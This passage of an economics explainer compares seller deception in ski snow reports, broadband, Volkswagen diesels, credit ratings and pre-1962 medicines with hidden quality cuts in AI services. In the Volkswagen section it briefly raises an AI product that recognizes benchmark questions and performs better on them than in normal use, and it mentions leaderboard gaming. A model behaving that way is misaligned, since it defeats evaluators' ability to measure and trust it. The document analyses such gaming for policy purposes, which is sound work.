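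The resorts with the most to gain exaggerated more. Those with slopes for expert skiers, who care most about fresh snow, added about 0.14 inches more on weekends than those without. Resorts without a money-back guarantee also exaggerated more than those with one. A guarantee may discourage exaggeration because disappointed skiers can claim a refund, much as liability improved quality in the laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. Honest resorts may also be more willing to offer a guarantee.

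In January 2009 a popular snow-report website added a feature to its iPhone app that let skiers post their own reports, even from the chairlift. These appeared below the resort's official figure. An earlier version of the study, *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2012), found that weekend exaggeration then fell by 0.22 to 0.27 inches more at resorts with good iPhone reception than at other resorts, which was enough to more or less end it there. The comparison helps separate the feature's effect from other changes that winter.

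The published version gives this result much less weight. It leaves the app out of its summary and covers it in one paragraph near the end, with the figures in an online appendix. The researchers still found that exaggeration disappeared after the app's new feature arrived, but they call the results "merely suggestive". Resorts with good reception may differ from the rest in other ways, and technology such as webcams on the slopes could also have made exaggeration riskier. The evidence that resorts exaggerate when it pays is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the app stopped them.

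The 2012 version also examined visits to the resorts' websites. Visits rose when a resort reported more snow on a weekday, but not when it did so on a weekend, so skiers seemed to discount weekend reports. If so, resorts gained little from exaggerating, and even a small increase in the risk of embarrassment could have made them stop. An AI seller that saves a lot of computing by cutting quality would need a stronger deterrent.

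Skiers can also check a claim far more easily than AI customers can. Anyone on the slope can see whether six inches of snow fell, and a resort can't show one skier more snow than another. Public complaints would therefore do less to deter small cuts in a model's quality, which subscribers can't see directly. Some resorts exaggerated even though they depended on repeat customers who could check the snow within minutes, which suggests that reputation alone won't keep every AI seller honest.

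### Have AI companies become more careful?

The number of enforcement cases doesn't show whether enforcement changes what firms claim. More cases might mean that companies are making more false claims, or only that agencies are looking harder. The FTC chairman was still complaining about inaccurate AI claims 15 months after the agency announced Operation AI Comply. That suggests the claims had not disappeared, but it doesn't show whether they had become rarer.

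A better test would compare what similar companies advertised before and after a case. Zinman and Zitzewitz recovered old snow reports from internet archives, and a researcher could do the same with AI companies' websites. The FTC's case against Workado in April 2025, over a tool that detects AI-written text, would be a good starting point because many companies sell similar tools.

In an invented example, before the case, 60% of the other companies selling such detectors advertised an accuracy figure without describing any test. A year later, 45% did. Among companies selling grammar checkers, which had less reason to worry about the case, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The case might explain the 9-point difference between the detector companies' 15-point decline and the grammar checker companies' 6-point decline, but that depends on whether the two groups would otherwise have changed in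 the same way.

The researcher would also have to check what replaced the missing figures, because a company that now publishes a proper test has given buyers better information, while one that has replaced "98% accurate" with "highly accurate" has reduced its legal risk but tells buyers less. Archived websites also don't show what a seller delivers, so a researcher using them would miss an undisclosed cut in a model's reasoning effort.

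## What happened in other industries that are costly to enter?

High entry costs can weaken or strengthen a seller's reason to be honest. A market that costs billions of dollars to enter has few competitors, so dissatisfied customers have fewer alternatives, and fewer rivals have the skill and motive to expose a false claim. But as Klein and Leffler's argument implies, sellers also have more to lose, because they can usually charge more and have more money invested.

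Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, could save $3 a month per subscriber by quietly using a smaller model. Suppose most of its rivals close and its profit per subscriber rises from $5 a month to $8. A lost subscriber then costs it $160 instead of $100. If 10% of subscribers notice the cut, honesty is more profitable as long as more than about 19% of those who notice leave. That many might well leave if they had ten other sellers to choose from, but many might stay if there were only one.

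Rivals can also test each other's products, advertise the results and sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. Having fewer rivals can make such tests more likely. Suppose a convincing test of Larkspur's model costs $1 million and would drive away customers worth $2 million. A single rival would gain all of those customers, so the test would be worth paying for. Four equal rivals would gain $500,000 each, so none of them would pay for the test alone. But a few large sellers that all mislead customers in the same way can easily avoid exposing each other, because any seller that exposed the practice would risk a test of its own product.

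The markets for broadband, diesel cars, credit ratings and medicines were all expensive to enter, and in each some sellers delivered less than they claimed. All four were at least partly regulated, as AI is, but the rules left something important unchecked.

### Broadband speeds

Cable and fiber networks cost billions of dollars to build, and many American homes have only one or two wired providers. Providers advertise a speed in megabits per second (Mbps). Customers can test their own connection in a minute, but a slow result might come from an old router or a busy website. State law prohibited deceptive advertising, but until 2011 nobody had independently measured the speeds that homes across the country received.

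That year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, published internet speeds measured by devices in thousands of volunteers' homes. It named the providers and focused on weeknights between 7 and 11 p.m., when networks are busiest. On average, providers delivered 87% of the advertised speed during those hours, but Cablevision delivered only about half.

Two months after the report, subscribers to Cablevision's 15 Mbps service were getting over 90% of that speed, according to the Benton Institute's *Broadband Speed*. By April 2012 the average provider delivered 96% of its advertised speed, and Cablevision delivered more than it advertised, according to the FCC's *2012 Measuring Broadband America July Report* (2012). The average advertised speed of the volunteers' plans rose from 11.1 to 14.3 Mbps and the speed they received rose from 10.6 to 14.6, so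 providers did not close the gap by advertising lower speeds.

The FCC achieved this without fining anyone. Providers that had done well advertised their results on television, so the measurements let rivals police each other at little cost. The FCC believes its first report contributed significantly to the improvement. But it was judging its own program and had no unmeasured providers for comparison. Some providers may already have planned to upgrade their networks.

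The gap between advertised and actual broadband speeds never closed completely. The FCC's *Thirteenth Measuring Broadband America Fixed Broadband Report* divided ten providers into 12 groups by technology and measured their speeds in autumn 2022. Eight groups reached their advertised speed at peak hours, and the other four delivered between 86% and 90% of it. A stricter measure is the speed that at least 80% of customers get at least 80% of the time. By that measure, internet service over telephone lines delivered only 63% to 72% of the advertised speed.

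Providers also had a reason to manipulate the measurements. A 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarized by TechNewsWorld, reported that companies gave better service to the households they knew the FCC was testing. According to Salon (2019), the investigation also reported that AT&T, Cox and Comcast were among the companies that pressed the FCC to remove unfavorable data.

New York's attorney general accused Time Warner Cable, which Charter bought in 2016 and renamed Spectrum, of inflating its results in the FCC's tests. Tellus Venture Associates' *Charter is ripping off Internet subscribers, says NY attorney general* quotes the complaint. The state sued in February 2017 after a 16-month investigation of internal documents and hundreds of thousands of speed tests, according to *Liar, Liar, ISP on Fire*.

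The state alleged that Time Warner Cable had leased 900,000 subscribers old modems that couldn't reliably reach even 20 Mbps, and had overloaded its network to save money. The company allegedly learned about the modems from the FCC's tests in early 2013. If so, the FCC's program both measured the gap and gave the state evidence that the company knew about it.

Charter told International Business Times that the advertisements dated from before its merger with Time Warner Cable. In court it argued that it had promised only speeds "up to" a maximum, and that the FCC's reports showed it met or exceeded those speeds. The trial judge in *People v Charter Communications, Inc* (New York Supreme Court, 2018) refused to dismiss the case. He held that an accurate disclosure to the FCC doesn't excuse a misleading advertisement, and that the words "up to" don't protect a seller whose own equipment prevents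 customers from reaching the maximum. He cited an earlier case against a lender that advertised credit limits of up to $2,500 when the actual limits were often below $400.

An appeals court unanimously agreed in *Matter of People v Charter Communications, Inc* (New York Appellate Division, First Department, 2018). Charter settled that December for what the state valued at $174 million. Of this, $62.5 million went to more than 700,000 subscribers in refunds of $75 to $150, according to WXXI News' *NYS announces record consumer fraud settlement with Charter/Spectrum over internet service*. Much of the rest was free channels and streaming, which probably cost Charter less than their retail price. MediaPost's *Charter Settles Suit Over Broadband Speeds For $174 Million* reports that Charter also agreed to substantiate the speeds it advertises.

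The FTC's case over AT&T's "unlimited" mobile data plans is closer to the disputes over AI usage limits. The FTC alleged that, starting in 2011, AT&T slowed customers' connections so much that browsing and video barely worked, in some cases after they had used only 2 gigabytes in a month. By October 2014 this had affected more than 3.5 million people. The FTC sued that month, but AT&T disputed the agency's authority to bring the case until an appeals court ruled for the FTC in 2018.

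AT&T and the FTC settled in 2019 for $60 million, or about $17 per affected customer, eight years after the throttling began. AT&T said in Next TV's *AT&T Pays $60M to Settle FTC Unlimited 'Throttling' Investigation* that settling was "in the best interests of consumers". The company must now disclose any limit close to its claim of unlimited data, and the FTC says a link or pop-up isn't enough. The FTC would find it harder to get the money today because of the Supreme Court's *AMG* ruling.

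American broadband providers must also display a standard label for each plan. The FCC (2026) relaxed the rules in July but still requires the label to show speeds and data allowances. Providers can now put the label behind a link or icon and no longer have to publish the data in machine-readable form, according to Lerman Senter's *Updated Broadband Label Rules Effective September 14, 2026*. Without machine-readable data, outsiders will find it harder to compare plans automatically.

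### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States and advertised them as clean. Buyers couldn't measure the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and the pollution mostly harmed other people, so even a careful owner had little reason to suspect anything.

Regulators tested Volkswagen's cars only in a laboratory, using a published procedure, and largely did not check emissions on the road. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's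 *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. An AI seller that recognizes benchmark questions could similarly make its product perform better on them than in normal use.

The discovery was partly luck, because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, had expected to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The work cost less than $100,000.

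The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that achieved little. It admitted to installing the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

The main American payments were:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to buyers | $9.5 billion |
| Reducing pollution and investing in green vehicles | $4.7 billion |
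| Criminal penalty | $2.8 billion |
| Civil penalties | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $18.5 billion |

The FTC reported that more than 86% of the buyers who completed the claims process returned their cars. The cars had sold for $28,000 on average, according to JURIST's *Volkswagen completes $9.5B consumer compensation program following FTC complaint* (2020). At that price, 590,000 cars brought in about $16.5 billion, so Volkswagen paid out more than customers had paid for the cars. Its net loss was smaller because it could repair and resell many of the returned cars. Worldwide, the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion.

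By Becker's rule, penalties on this scale should deter even when detection is unlikely. If cheating had raised Volkswagen's profit by a tenth of those sales, or $1.65 billion, any chance of a sanction above 9% would have made it unprofitable on average. The company could also have foreseen a large penalty, because the law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car. That comes to about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars that Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* says were first under suspicion. The cheating went undetected for years, and the people responsible presumably thought nobody would catch them.

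Other carmakers had the engineers and laboratories to expose Volkswagen, but didn't do so publicly. Two of them, Fiat Chrysler and Daimler, later paid to settle American allegations about their own diesel software. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The case shows that a few large rivals can agree to limit quality, although it didn't concern cheating software.

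Exposing one company's misconduct can also damage its competitors' reputations. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) found that the Volkswagen emissions scandal reduced American sales of other German carmakers. A company that expects this has less reason to reveal a competitor's misconduct.

Within a week of accusing Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, the EPA announced that it would add checks for such software. The European Union made on-road tests compulsory for new models from September 2017, although it at first let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. It had begun planning those tests before the scandal.

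### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue well over 90% of ratings. A new agency needs years of results before investors trust it, and for decades it also needed official recognition that the SEC rarely granted.

Credit rating agencies originally charged investors, but since the 1970s the organizations issuing the debt have usually paid. This mattered most before the financial crisis of 2008, when banks bundled home loans into securities and divided these into slices. The top slice was the last to lose money if homeowners stopped paying. Banks wanted the slice rated triple-A, the highest rating, to be as large as possible, and could hire another agency if one was too strict.

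Investors often lacked the loan data needed to check a rating, and a rating can take years to prove wrong. Many needed highly rated securities to satisfy their own regulators, whatever they thought of the ratings. The SEC supervised the rating agencies but had no power to regulate their methods, so no authority checked whether their ratings were accurate.

In a 2007 message that became public after the crash, an analyst at the rating agency S&P joked that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In 2006 Moody's gave its triple-A rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress created, reported that 83% of that year's triple-A mortgage securities later lost the rating.

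Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). They found that a leading rating agency often rated a larger share of a CDO triple-A than its own main model supported. The CDOs with the largest departures from the model later suffered the worst downgrades. A few skeptics had warned about the ratings, but most investors learned how unreliable the ratings were only when homeowners defaulted.

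The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 over its claims that its ratings were objective and independent. S&P argued that these claims were puffery, but the judge disagreed. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P admitted that concern for its business with issuers had influenced updates to one of its models, but it did not admit to breaking the law. Moody's settled similar claims for nearly $864 million in 2017. Both agencies still dominate the market.

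Congress increased credit rating agencies' legal liability in 2010. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that corporate bond ratings then became lower but no more accurate. The agencies gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being pessimistic. Once they became liable for ratings printed in certain sale documents, they also refused to let issuers print them there, and the SEC stopped requiring issuers to do so.

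More competition didn't reliably help either. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied the period when Fitch was taking business from the two larger agencies. Where Fitch gained more market share, the other two gave more generous ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well.

Competition worked better when the new rival's customers were investors. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more accurate after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began rating the same companies. An organization that tests AI models would also have to choose who pays it. If it depended on fees from AI companies, it might lose clients by publishing low scores, whereas businesses that buy AI products would have little reason to pay for flattering ones.

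### Medicines before 1962

In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, the US Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new medicines were safe. Companies didn't have to show that the medicines worked, although the law prohibited false claims on labels.

Patients and doctors couldn't easily tell from experience whether a drug worked. Suppose 60% of patients recover from an illness without treatment and 70% recover with a drug. A study would need about 350 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably, by the formula used earlier for benchmark scores. A doctor who treats 20 such patients a year would learn almost nothing from their results. Developing a drug was expensive, and patents kept rivals from selling the same one. A rival with a different drug could have run such a study, but it would have risked finding that its own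 drug was no better.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices and marketing in 1959. His bill gained support after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had not approved thalidomide. The disaster was a failure of safety testing, but it also gave Congress a reason to act on effectiveness. From October 1962, drug companies had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies.

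The new standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 for safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, nearly a third of those it had judged. Another 167 were still undecided. Some of the rejected products may have helped patients, because the FDA found a product not effective if nobody had adequate evidence that it worked.

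Companies generally lost the right to sell such a product but didn't have to repay past customers. Some fought to keep that right. Upjohn, for example, went to court to keep selling Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, and lost in 1970. The whole review took nearly two decades, and companies could keep selling many of the drugs while they waited for a decision.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman argued that the law had done more harm than good. He reported that companies had introduced over 40 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962 but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. He also argued that the market had already punished sellers of ineffective drugs. The FDA's results don't necessarily contradict this, since many of the products that failed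 may have sold poorly.

Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which didn't yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the two countries were otherwise similar, the 1962 law explains only part of the American decline.

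A count of new drugs also gives a useless drug the same weight as a valuable one. Katz (2007) argues in *Pharmaceutical Lemons* that requiring proof of effectiveness encourages worthwhile research because it lets buyers tell good drugs from bad, which solves the problem Akerlof described. But the studies are expensive, so the rule raised the cost of entering the industry. Compulsory tests for AI models could similarly favor large developers, unless the tests were cheap or someone else paid for them.

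### How far the comparison goes

| Industry | Cost of entry | Could buyers measure quality? | Independent testing | What went unchecked | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | Very high | Partly, with a speed test | From 2011, in volunteers' homes | Speeds delivered to homes | $174 million for Charter and $60 million for AT&T |
| Diesel cars | Very high | No | Road tests published in 2014 | Emissions on the road | $18.5 billion in the US |
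| Credit ratings | High, mainly because of reputation and official recognition | Only after defaults | Little before the crisis | Accuracy of ratings | $1.375 billion for S&P and $864 million for Moody's |
| Medicines before 1962 | High, and higher after the law | Rarely | Reviews of older drugs from 1966 | Effectiveness | Usually loss of the product |
| AI services | Very high for leading models, low for resellers | Usage and outages, but barely which model answers | Benchmarks and black-box tests | Delivered quality after launch | None yet for a secret cut in quality by a leading developer |

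In the broadband and diesel cases, outsiders found the gap between claimed and actual performance by measuring the product in ordinary use, where the seller had less control over the result. They could agree on what to measure because a megabit is the same for every household and the law set a limit for nitrogen oxides. AI has no single agreed measure of quality. A new version may write better code but worse letters, so a regulator that published one overall score would have to decide how much each matters. Sellers would then have a reason to improve that score even if other qualities got worse, as companies have done with chatbot leaderboards.

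AI services also change far more often than cars, medicines or broadband networks, sometimes weekly. A Jetta from 2012 still had the same software when the engineers tested it, and a drug company generally needs the FDA's permission to change a medicine's formula. The FCC took three months to publish its April 2012 measurements, which was fast enough because networks change slowly. A report on a chatbot that took as long might describe a version that no longer exists. Volunteers could send test requests from ordinary accounts every day, but the seller might identify those accounts, as broadband companies reportedly identified the FCC's test households.

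Volkswagen's penalty is also a poor guide to what an AI company would pay. Much of it was for pollution or for buying back cars that violated emissions rules. An AI company that gave slightly worse answers for a month would have nothing to buy back, and each subscriber would have lost a few dollars.

These four industries are also well known because something went wrong in them. They show how misrepresentation can last in a market with few sellers, but not how common it is, because an industry whose companies kept their promises would leave no lawsuits or official inquiries to study.
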